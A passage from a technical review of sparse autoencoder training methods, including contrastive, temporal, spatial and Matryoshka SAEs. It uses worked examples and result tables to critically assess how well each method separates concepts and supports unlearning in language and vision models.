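The factor σ, the standard deviation of each entry, undoes the standardization of the SAE's input. The same set of latents is used for every text, and a latent that doesn't fire leaves the activation unchanged. Subtracting from the original activation is better than replacing it with an edited reconstruction, because replacement adds the SAE's reconstruction error. In Zehavi and colleagues' tests, that error reduced performance on retained and Wiki text before they removed any latent.

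At α = 1, the formula removes exactly what the selected latents contribute. The search for the best strength began with values from 2 to 32, which reverse that contribution rather than just remove it. Success at these strengths shows that adjusting the latents is an effective way to change the model's answers, but not that the latents contain all of the model's information about the author.

### What SCALPEL achieved

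The experiments used three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, fine-tuned on TOFU. Zehavi and colleagues compared SCALPEL with an ordinary SAE, a contrastive SAE with a single block, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), an older way of splitting data into parts. They also compared it with two methods that change the model's weights. Gradient Difference raises the training loss on the texts to be forgotten while lowering it on the others, and RMU pushes the activations for the texts to be forgotten in a random direction.

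The table gives the best margin each method reached during tuning. The margin is the average probability of the correct answer on two sets of questions whose answers the model should keep, minus the average probability of the correct answer on questions about authors it should forget.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.020 | about 0 | 0.020 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
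| Contrastive SAE, one block | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Each figure is the best of 20 to 25 trials, so it is somewhat optimistic. In the final benchmark, with five complete runs per model, unlearning with the contrastive SAEs again did much less damage than with the ordinary SAE and was competitive with the methods that change weights. The paper's remark that the ordinary SAE reached no useful margin on any model is too strong for Gemma, where it got 60% of the way. The ordinary SAE was also small, with at most 8,192 latents, and part of its poor result may be due to hedging.

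Using the codes in Qwen, Zehavi and colleagues took the average similarity between tokens about each author and subtracted the average similarity between those tokens and the background. The difference was −0.01 for the ordinary SAE, 0.27 for the contrastive SAE and 0.43 for SCALPEL. The average selectivity of the five best latents per author was 1.9, 4.0 and 24.5, respectively.

It is unclear why the second block made the best latents six times as selective without improving the margin. The contrastive SAE's latents may already have been selective enough when the threshold and strength could be chosen freely. The score may also exaggerate the difference, since it becomes very large when the background average is close to zero, and the contrastive loss directly lowers that average. Still, across 50 pairs of a latent and an author, removing a single latent worked better on average when its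 score was higher, though the relationship was loose.

A latent with a selectivity of 24.5 can also have most of its activity on other text. If an author accounts for 0.5% of all text, a latent that is 24.5 times as active on that author's text as elsewhere has only 11% of its total activity on that author's text. Precision on realistic text is more relevant than selectivity for detecting the author.

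#### The assumptions behind the theorem

Zehavi and colleagues prove that InfoNCE reaches its minimum exactly when all codes for one author point in the same direction and share no latent with the negatives. The proof assumes non-negative codes and decoder directions whose lengths stay within fixed bounds. To conclude that the complete loss is also lower for these separated codes than for mixed ones, they further assume that separated codes exist with about the same reconstruction loss and sparsity. This assumption fails in absorption and hedging, where mixed codes do better on reconstruction or sparsity. The theorem also does not show that training finds the separated codes.

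They also bound how far codes can be from the ideal when the loss is not quite minimal. If the ratio A⁻/A⁺ is at most 1 + δ times its smallest possible value, the average similarity to the negatives is at most τδ. In the example with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the ratio is about 558 times its minimum, so the bound is 56, which is uninformative because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. The bound becomes informative only when the loss is below about 0.001. The measured codes had a similarity difference of 0.43, well short of the ideal value of 1.

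A second result bounds the average change to background activations in terms of the selectivity threshold. The bound follows almost directly from the definition of the score, and it covers the size of the change, not its effect on the model's output. The facts also remain in the model's weights, so the filter suppresses them only while it is running.

### Encoding the difference between two inputs

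Pairs can also change what the SAE reconstructs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, proposed the sparse shift autoencoder, and later retitled the paper *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). Its input is the difference between the activations of two paired texts, δ = f(x̃) − f(x). If activations are sums of concept directions, everything the two texts share cancels, and δ contains only the concepts that changed. The autoencoder then solves

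minimize E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₁ ≤ β

where r is the encoder and q the decoder. Neither has a ReLU, so a latent can be positive when a concept appears and negative when it disappears. Each decoder direction then serves as a steering vector for one concept. The pairs may differ in several unknown concepts at once, which makes them cheap to collect, for example from social media posts and their replies.

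Joshi and colleagues prove that the ideal version, which limits the number of active latents instead of their L1 sum, recovers the true concept changes up to order and scale. This result requires four assumptions. Activations must depend linearly on concepts. The directions of the concepts that vary must be linearly independent, so no more concepts can vary than the activation has entries. The changes in the data must span all these concepts. Finally, the changes must be diverse enough: for every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

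The last part excludes many natural concepts. A switch from English to French, one of the concepts in the experiments, is hard to describe as a continuous amount. Suppose instead that a pair can change concept a, concept b or both, always by exactly 1. With separate latents for a and b, one latent is active when one concept changes and two are active when both change. With a mixed solution, which has latents for a and a + b, one latent is active when a changes alone or both change, and two are active when b changes alone, because b is the second direction minus the first. The mixed solution is therefore sparser whenever joint changes are more common than changes in b alone. Continuous sizes prevent this because a joint change then almost never has equal amounts of a and b, so the mixed solution needs two latents for joint changes too.

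The experiments used last-token activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The true concept values are unknown there, so Joshi and colleagues measured how well the decoder directions from different random starts agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. When only the language changed, the score was 0.99 with or without the sparsity constraint. On pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, it was 0.95 with the constraint and 0.88 without it. The gap was widest for phrases such as "purple toroidal shoe", in which up to three attributes changed. There the score was 0.91 with the constraint and 0.66 without it.

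Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the true concepts but not sufficient, because all runs can converge to the same mixture. The phrase data also violate the theorem's second assumption. They have three attributes with ten values each, and the 135 "concepts" are the 45 contrasts between pairs of values for each attribute. If each value has its own direction, the change from purple to blue is the change from purple to red plus the change from red to blue. The 45 contrasts then span at most nine dimensions per attribute, or 27 in total, so the 135 directions can't be independent. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the phrase data, where the method had its largest advantage.

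They tested steering by checking whether adding a learned direction moved an activation closer to that of the changed text, but they did not generate any text with the steered activations. The directions did move activations closer, and those learned on words for household objects also worked on words for professions. The comparison does not include an ordinary SAE, so it shows that sparsity helps when training on differences, but not whether training on differences helps in the first place.

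### When matched pairs fuse two directions

Pulling matched codes together can destroy a distinction that the SAE would otherwise have kept. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, analysed this for image–text models such as CLIP, where a picture and its caption form a natural pair. An ordinary SAE trained on both often uses one latent for baseball in pictures and another for baseball in captions. Kaushik and colleagues proposed a group penalty in 2026 to bring them together. For a matched pair x and y, it adds to the reconstruction loss

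λ Σ_j √( z_j(x)² + z_j(y)² )

where j runs over the latents. If a latent has the value 1 on both inputs, it adds √2 ≈ 1.41 to the sum. Two latents that each fire on one input add 2. The penalty therefore favours a shared latent.

Let the picture contain only the direction φ and the caption only ψ, both of length 1 and with a cosine of ρ between them. Separate latents reconstruct both inputs exactly, so the only cost is the penalty, 2λ. The best shared latent points halfway between φ and ψ. It has the value √((1 + ρ)/2) on each input and leaves a squared error of (1 − ρ)/2 on each, so the total cost is

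(1 − ρ) + λ√(1 + ρ)

With λ = 0.5, separate latents give a loss of 1.00 whatever the angle between the two directions. At ρ = 0.5, a shared latent gives a loss of 1.11, so the SAE keeps the directions separate. At ρ = 0.8, the shared latent's loss is only 0.87, so the SAE merges them. For ρ = 0.5, the SAE switches abruptly from separate latents to a shared one at λ ≈ 0.65, and above λ ≈ 1.22 the loss is lowest when all latents stay at zero. Lee and colleagues derive these thresholds for a single concept and an SAE with one active latent and tied encoder and decoder weights, so the exact values will not carry over to larger SAEs.

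In this setting, φ and ψ represent the same concept, and the penalty is meant to merge them. The resulting decoder direction fits neither pictures nor captions exactly. But the calculation doesn't depend on φ and ψ having the same meaning. If one member of a pair regularly contains one concept and the other member contains a different concept with a similar direction, the penalty merges them just as easily. This could happen with questions paired with their answers.

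The risk also applies to losses other than the group penalty. For a loss that directly rewards the inner product of matched codes, Lee and colleagues found a similar threshold of λ = 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.67 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.22 at ρ = 0.8. InfoNCE pulls positives together similarly, but its negatives can help keep two concepts from merging if they contain one without the other. SCALPEL's positives include tokens about an author's birthplace and about the same author's prizes, so its loss favours latents for the author over latents for individual facts.

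Real embeddings have such distinct directions. Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs on pictures and captions and looked for latents that fired on the same pairs. The two latents for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their decoder directions was only 0.58. Across four image–text models, even the most strongly correlated latents usually pointed in clearly different directions. Training noise can also produce a cosine below 1 between two separately trained SAEs, so the model may not account for all of this distance.

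Their alternative is to leave the matching until after training. They train the two SAEs without any pair loss, compute the correlation between every picture latent and every caption latent over the matched pairs, and choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. This only renumbers the latents and leaves their directions alone. They compared the methods on CLIP embeddings with the same total number of parameters:

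| Training | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with inner-product reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE with group penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The reconstruction errors and caption rankings are for the MS-COCO image collection. Matching afterwards more than doubled the share of correct captions without raising the reconstruction error, while the group penalty raised the error by 17%. The penalty was slightly better at classifying ImageNet pictures by comparing them with class names, so fused directions are not worse for every purpose. Matching afterwards requires inputs that fall into two known groups, such as pictures and captions. Paraphrases of an author have no such division, so the main protection against unwanted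 fusion is to choose pairs that share the intended concept and as little else as possible.

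## Training with neighbouring tokens or patches

Contrastive training needs matched inputs, which someone has to supply, for example by rewriting texts or collecting captions. Neighbouring tokens in a text and patches in an image are already matched. Methods that use them need no labels, but they assume that meaning changes slowly along a text or across an image, while word form and local texture change fast. If that is right, a latent that keeps its value from one token to the next probably represents a subject or a style, and one whose value changes abruptly probably represents a word or a part of speech.

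Activations are partly predictable from those of earlier tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of an activation's variance, although 500 vectors span a large subspace and would capture some of that variance anyway. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a latent in an ordinary SAE fires, later activations keep pointing more than usual along its decoder direction. This effect fades more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so it depends partly on the continuity of the document.

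### The Temporal SAE loss

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the dictionary before training. The first 20% of about 16,000 latents form a high-level group, meant for meaning, and the rest form a low-level group. The loss has three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + α L_contr

The first term trains the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, and the second trains the whole code to reconstruct it. The groups are thus nested dictionaries, and the low-level latents learn what the high-level ones fail to reconstruct. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 latents active, so the loss needs no sparsity term.

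The contrastive term applies only to the high-level group. Each batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens, shuffled so that most pairs come from different texts. The positive for the later token's high-level code is the earlier token's code, and the negatives are the codes of the earlier tokens in the other N − 1 pairs. The loss is InfoNCE on cosine similarities, computed once with the later token as anchor and once with the earlier one. Bhalla and colleagues set α to 1.

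The loss has no temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1, so a negative with a similarity of 0.6 is pushed away only 1.5 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.2. Each direction of the loss would be ln N if every code were identical, and about ln N − 1 with perfect codes in a large batch.

As an example, take the sentence pair "Leaves absorb sunlight. They release oxygen." The values are invented:

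| Latent | Group | Leaves | absorb | sunlight | . | They | release | oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | high | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Textbook style | high | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capitalized first word | low | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb | low | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Full stop | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high-level codes of "absorb" and "sunlight" are both (4, 3), so their similarity is 1. If the verb latent were in the high-level group, the codes would be (4, 3, 5) and (4, 3, 0), and the similarity would drop to 0.71. The loss is therefore lower when the verb latent is kept out of that group. In a real model that reads from left to right, the first value in the first row would be lower, because "Leaves" could still be a verb at that point.

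### What Temporal SAEs achieved

Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the Pile, a large text collection. Their main baseline was a Matryoshka SAE with the same 20:80 split and no contrastive term. To measure smoothness, they took each latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens, divided by the change in the activation, and averaged over the latents that fired in the text. Lower values mean smoother latents.

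| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Jump, all latents | Jump, high-level | Jump, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

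Reconstruction barely worsened. The code as a whole became barely smoother, so the loss mainly sorted smooth and jumpy latents into different groups. The scale of the latent values doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups. On a wavelet measure that compares fast with slow variation, the high-level group scored 3.85 and the corresponding Matryoshka group scored 7.94.

When Luo and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on the same layers, they got the same jumps for Gemma, 0.10 and 0.15. For Pythia the order was reversed, with 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level group. These are close to the original values swapped, so the columns may have been mixed up. But they also found no clear difference between the two groups in how long their signals persisted. Their results call for some caution because they were testing a competitor to their own method.

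Bhalla and colleagues tested what the latents represent by training probes on a few latents at a time, using exam questions from MMLU. The probes predicted the subject category of a token's question (semantics), which question the token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). Temporal SAEs did clearly better than both baselines on semantics and context, with little or no loss on syntax. The high-level group of latents carried more of the information about semantics and context, but information about syntax was spread equally over both groups.

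The Temporal SAE paper tested steering by raising single latents in Gemma and having a Llama model grade whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. Temporal SAEs gave better combinations of the two grades than the paper's own Matryoshka SAE and a public one, which tended to repeat tokens at high steering strengths. The comparison with the public SAE is imperfect because its latents had narrower descriptions, which are harder for an output to match.

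If the numbering follows the paper's convention of putting the high-level group first, 7 of the 29 Temporal latents in the list of steered latents are low-level, including those for vaccines, metastasis and psychology. The high-level group contains a latent described as "words related to Colorado or colon", which share letters but not a meaning.

The ablations used Pythia and probes on five latents. The table shows changes from the normal Temporal SAE:

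| Change | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive drawn from the previous 24 tokens | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference instead of contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the last row, which Bhalla and colleagues label "No Contrastive", the contrastive loss is replaced with α‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖², which pulls neighbouring latents together and has no negatives. Scaling down the latents also lowers this penalty, as it does the L1 penalty. The row therefore shows that the negatives matter, but not the effect of dropping the temporal term entirely. The comparison with the Matryoshka SAE isolates that effect.

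### Spatial-SAE

Spatial-SAE applies the same idea to images. Mencattini and colleagues developed it in their paper on fragmented visual concepts because the standard loss does not account for how patches are arranged. The loss penalises a grass latent that misses patches in the middle of a lawn no more than one that is active across the whole lawn. In DINOv2, a vision model, a patch's true neighbours explain more of its activation than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image, so position adds information beyond what all the patches in an image share.

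Their remedy splits the code of patch i into a smooth part s_i and an innovation part r_i, meant for edges and small objects. To the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms it adds

(μ/2) [ Σ ‖s_i − s_j‖² + κ Σ ‖r_i‖² − Σ ‖r_i − r_j‖² ]

The first and last sums run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The first favours similar smooth codes within each pair, and the last favours different innovation codes. The constant κ is just large enough to keep the innovation penalty nonnegative.

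In the DINOv2 experiments, a patch away from the border has 12 neighbours and κ is about 16. A latent with the value 1 on every patch incurs no penalty as a smooth latent and a penalty of about 16 per patch as an innovation latent. If it fires with the value 1 on only one isolated patch, the penalty is 12 as a smooth latent and about 16 − 12 = 4 as an innovation latent. The penalty therefore favours putting constant content in the smooth stream and isolated content in the innovation stream, as intended.

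The implementation weakens this preference by dividing each penalty by the number of latents in its stream. The selected TopK model has 2,688 smooth and 384 innovation latents, so the penalty for the isolated latent is 12/2,688 ≈ 0.004 in the smooth stream and 4/384 ≈ 0.010 in the innovation stream. The encoder still directs local detail to the innovation stream, because it computes a patch's smooth code from the neighbours alone and gives the innovation encoder only what the smooth code failed to reconstruct.

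Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on synthetic images with known concepts, in 300 matched runs for each of four sparsity rules. It recovered where concepts were active more accurately in every run with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% of runs with ReLU. Its reconstructions were better in every run with JumpReLU and worse in every run with the other three rules. The synthetic images consisted of smooth regions plus local details, which suits the method, although they were not drawn from its prior.

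On DINOv2 they used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a label. For each class they took the latent with the highest F1 and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe. With an L0 of 16, the averages in percent were:

| Sparsity rule | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, Spatial-SAE | Relative F1, standard | Relative F1, Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.4 | 52.4 | 57.5 | 65.4 |
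| BatchTopK | 69.2 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| ReLU | 53.7 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| JumpReLU | 52.2 | 41.4 | 52.1 | 56.7 |

The gains also appeared without retuning on a second image collection, COCO-Stuff, where they were 1.4 to 7.1 points of relative F1. Spatial-SAE's latents also scored higher for consistency in blind ratings by a language model.

With TopK, the unexplained variance rose from 30% to 48%, so it is hard to accept Mencattini and colleagues' description of the decline in reconstruction as modest. The decline was largest for fine detail, and they regard it as expected under the rate-distortion-polysemanticity tradeoff. In their results for other values of L0, Spatial-SAE needed 256 active latents to explain 69.1% of the variance, about as much as the standard SAE explained with 16. At those settings Spatial-SAE had no advantage in relative F1, scoring 57.3 against 57.5. It kept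 some advantage when both explained 61.1% of the variance, scoring 61.0 with 64 latents against the standard SAE's 58.0 with 8.

The F1 score also misses some false positives, because it counts patches only from images that contain the class. A latent for grass can fire on green carpets in other images without lowering its score. The score mainly measures how well a latent covers an object within a scene, which is the property that the spatial penalty promotes. Evidence for selectivity across scenes comes from the language model's ratings, which cover only the seven strongest images for each latent.

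### Where the assumption fails

Some meanings occur at a single token. For example, the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) cite evidence that models concentrate information about a sentence on its full stop and information about a name on the name's last token. They also observe that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions and don't vary smoothly. The temporal loss treats such a latent the same way as the verb latent in the example above. The low-level group can still include the latent, but the loss doesn't help separate it from word forms there.

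Der and colleagues train an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, so a latent can represent the turn without firing evenly across it. In one hand-picked example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Latents for incorrect answers were active in the turn-averaged SAE, while only latents for digits and numerical reasoning were active in the ordinary one. But averaging dilutes concepts that appear only once. In a turn of 300 tokens, a one-token signal shrinks to a 300th of its size.

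An abrupt change of subject creates false positives. If "The court adjourned" directly follows "Leaves absorb sunlight", the loss pulls the code for a token about law towards the code for one about plants. This is rare when the paired tokens are adjacent. If the subject changes every 250 tokens, 0.4% of adjacent pairs straddle a change. If each token is instead paired with a random one of the previous 24, the average distance is 12.5 tokens and the share rises to 5%.

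Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts and found that the most active latents usually changed at the joins, though some kept firing in the next text. They suggest this happens because the model itself retains the earlier context, which is plausible, but a latent that had learned to change slowly would also keep firing. Lubana and colleagues instead predict part of each activation from the context and use a sparse code only for what is new, so the code doesn't have to stay constant.

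The most serious problem for separation is that two concepts can span the same passage. For example, a text about cooking that is written as instructions has both properties throughout. A single latent for the combination is as smooth across tokens as two separate latents, and it uses less of the sparsity budget.

Other texts don't necessarily correct this. Suppose two texts are about cooking, one written as instructions and the other as a story. With separate latents for cooking, instructions and story, their codes are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With one latent per combination, the similarity is 0. The two texts are negatives for each other, so the combined latents give a lower contrastive loss. They are also sparser, because each text activates one latent instead of two. If the concept directions are orthogonal, reconstruction is equally exact in both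 cases. The main obstacle to learning combined latents is the size of the dictionary, since 20 subjects and 10 styles need 30 separate latents but 200 combined ones.

### Is smoothness the same as separation?

Taken to the extreme, this preference would give every document its own latents, which would be perfectly smooth but nearly useless as concepts. The ablation with more distant positives suggests a shift towards such latents. It made them much better for identifying which question a token came from, by 0.11, but slightly worse for identifying the question's subject.

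Temporal SAEs beat the baselines on subject categories. This shows that they do more than recognize documents only if the probes were tested on questions absent from their training data, because otherwise a probe could predict a question's category from a latent that recognizes that question. On a standard absorption test, which measures separation more directly, they did no better than the Matryoshka SAE, with a mean fraction of 0.24 against 0.22. Bhalla and colleagues also claim fewer split latents, but their table reports 2.19 for Temporal SAEs and 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE. The absorption test uses first letters, which belong to the unconstrained low-level group, so it provides little evidence about topics.

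Spatial-SAE provides the clearest evidence that smoothness and separation can come apart. Mencattini and colleagues measured coherence as how much more similar the codes are within a labelled region than across regions, at equal distances. For TopK, with a simpler encoder, they raised the penalty weight μ in steps. These are the median changes in percentage points, with coherence multiplied by 100:

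| Change in μ | Relative F1 | Coherence | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | +6.5 | +2.5 | −5.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | +6.8 | +0.1 | −25.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | −43.1 | +16.0 | −27.9 |

In the last step, the codes followed regions much better, but single latents stopped matching classes, so choosing μ by coherence would have selected the worst setting. The opposite happened at μ = 0.001, where splitting the code into two streams instead of smoothing all of it raised relative F1 by 6.1 points but lowered average coherence by 2.9.

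For video, training with neighbouring frames instead of tokens or patches gave a small gain in purity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the 50 purest latents had an average action purity of 1.36 out of 8 in a standard SAE and 1.60 with temporal contrastive training.

A running average over tokens can make a latent smooth without changing what it detects. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues replaces each latent's value a_t with h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t, and learns a separate λ for each latent from reconstruction alone. A λ near 1 makes any latent smooth. Automatic explanations predicted firing less accurately for the slowest 1% of latents (a score of 0.79 on Gemma) than for the faster half (0.89).

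As a group, however, the slow latents were informative. Luo and colleagues joined MMLU passages on different subjects and trained a probe to predict the subject at each token. A probe on the slowest latents did nearly as well as one on latents chosen using subject labels, and much better than one on the same number of latents from a Temporal SAE, even when the selection started with that SAE's high-level group. This shows that the slow latents together track the subject as the text changes, but not that each subject has its own latent, because a probe can succeed by combining many latents even if none of them represents a single subject.

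## Training without labels by constraining the dictionary

An SAE can also learn to separate concepts using any collection of activations, without labels, pairs or order, if the loss restricts what kind of dictionary it learns. Most of these restrictions assume something about well-separated latents, for example that general latents can reconstruct activations without the specific ones, or that decoder directions lie far apart. If the assumption is wrong, the SAE may misrepresent concepts that an ordinary SAE would have represented correctly.

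### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points m. At each cut-off, the first m latents have to reconstruct the activation without the others:

L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and L_aux is the usual auxiliary loss for reducing dead latents. The main experiments used 65,536 latents with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, so all five reconstructions use parts of the same code.

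The loss is designed to reduce absorption. Take again the general concept g and the specific concept s that never occurs without it. Suppose the inner level contains only the general latent and the outer level contains both. On an input with both concepts, the separated solution has an error of 1 at the inner level, because s is missing, and no error at the outer level. In the merged solution, the general latent is inactive, so the inner level reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. Merging still lowers the L1 sum from 2 to 1.41, but it now reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7, whereas without the inner level's error term it would do so at any λ above zero.

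Bussmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. The concepts form a tree, and a child can occur only when its parent does, just as a comma is always a punctuation mark. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the parent latents did not activate when a child was present, and the child latents pointed partly along the parent's direction. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, the parent latents stayed active and almost every latent matched one concept. This comparison may overstate the benefit of Matryoshka training, because the settings listed as specific to the Matryoshka SAE include a controller that steers L0 towards its true average of 1.23. Merging lowers L0, so holding L0 at the true value discourages merging even without nested levels.

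The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is stronger, because all the SAEs there saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. These are the SAEBench results at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs also did better on a test that removed the latents for one concept and checked that other concepts remained. Automatic descriptions of their latents were about as accurate as for BatchTopK. Unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, the language model's loss was about the same whichever SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations. On models trained only on board games, Matryoshka training had no clear advantage, and it did somewhat worse on the chess model at an L0 above 150.

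The size of the effect depends on the number of levels and how they are weighted. With three levels instead of five, absorption was worse but the language model's loss was better. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further but clearly worsened the language model's loss and the automatic descriptions. Weighting each level by the number of latents it adds, which favours the full dictionary, brought back some of the absorption. Having only two levels may partly explain why Bhalla and colleagues measured an absorption fraction of 0.22 for a Matryoshka SAE, though their L0 was also lower.

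Each inner level is a narrow SAE and therefore prone to hedging, but the nested loss limits this better than one might expect. In the earlier one-latent calculation, where g was alone in 20% of inputs and together with s in 5%, the latent contained s at 0.24 times the weight of g. Now add an outer level with a second latent for s, give both levels equal weight and ignore sparsity. The outer level gains nothing from the mixture, because its second latent can supply s, but it suffers from the mixture whenever g occurs alone. The summed loss is

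0.4 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

and it is lowest at tan 2θ = 0.25, where the weight of s is only 0.12.

This correction requires gradients from the outer level to reach the inner latents. Bussmann and colleagues tried blocking those gradients. At low L0 this reduced absorption further, but it worsened the language model's loss and the removal of unwanted correlations. More hedging in the inner levels would explain both problems, although they did not measure hedging.

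Nesting also shifts most of the activity to the front of the dictionary. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents supplied about 22 of the 32 active ones. The other 94% of the dictionary supplied the remaining ten, which leaves only a small part of the sparsity budget for specific concepts.

### When a parent replaces its children

That competition can also cause a different failure, in which the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse when this solution has the lower loss. They also call it absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of the failure SAEBench measures.

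Their model is a family of concepts with a shared parent direction v. Each child has the direction u_i = v + α r_i, where the residuals r_i are orthogonal to v and to each other, and v and the r_i have length 1. If k children are present, the activation is

x = k v + α Σ r_i

with the sum running over those children. Each active latent costs λ. A dictionary of children reconstructs x exactly with k latents, at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent and leaves the residuals as error, at a cost of λ + α²k. The parent is cheaper when λ exceeds

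λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two children and 1.33 for four. With one child there is no threshold, because replacing one latent with another saves nothing. So the formula does not explain the "short" example, which involved a single specific latent.

Zhang and colleagues derive a lower threshold for Matryoshka training. If the smallest level already contains a latent along v, activating another latent for a residual adds λ to the loss and removes an error of α², so the residuals drop out once λ exceeds α², whatever k is. At α = 1, k = 2 and λ = 1.5, a standard SAE would have a lower loss if it kept both children (3 rather than 3.5), while the Matryoshka SAE would keep only the parent. Matryoshka training can therefore reduce the gaps in general latents but still lose specific concepts at a lower λ.

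This conclusion depends on the smallest level learning v, which Zhang and colleagues concede needs a further assumption. Under their own model, the level appears to learn a different direction. Taken alone, a level with one latent has the lowest error when that latent points at the average child, v + (α/K) Σ r_i, where the sum now covers all K children in the family. With α = 1, this direction is 27 degrees from v for a family of four and 14 degrees for a family of sixteen. Subtracting the mean activation doesn't change the direction. The argument also assumes a penalty for each active latent, whereas TopK fixes the number of active latents.

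The experimental support is mixed. The threshold matched the simulated costs in all 30 settings, but this mainly confirms the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on simulated data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings, and the other four settings all had 16 children. On the language model Pythia-160M, a preregistered test failed because the correlation between the predicted threshold and a measure of absorption was +0.41, when it had to be −0.6 or lower. Zhang and colleagues attributed this largely to the size of the families and developed new measures on the same data. On new families, these measures gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. This replication is evidence of family structure in the decoder directions, but not of a sharp threshold in trained language-model SAEs.

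They also rule out hedging because encoder and decoder directions had a median cosine of 0.94, but a high cosine does not rule it out, because hedging put the same mixture into both directions in the one-latent experiment.

### Penalties on similar decoder directions

A more direct approach is to penalize decoder directions for being similar. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains a TopK SAE with the loss

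L = ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ ‖tril(DᵀD)‖²

The columns of D are the decoder directions, and tril keeps the lower triangle of the matrix of their inner products, so each pair counts once. If the directions have length 1, the penalty is the sum of squared cosines over all pairs, apart from a constant.

A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't be orthogonal, but can come close. For 8,192 directions in 1,536 dimensions, the root mean square cosine between pairs must be at least 0.023. The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle, since 65,536 latents form more than two billion pairs.

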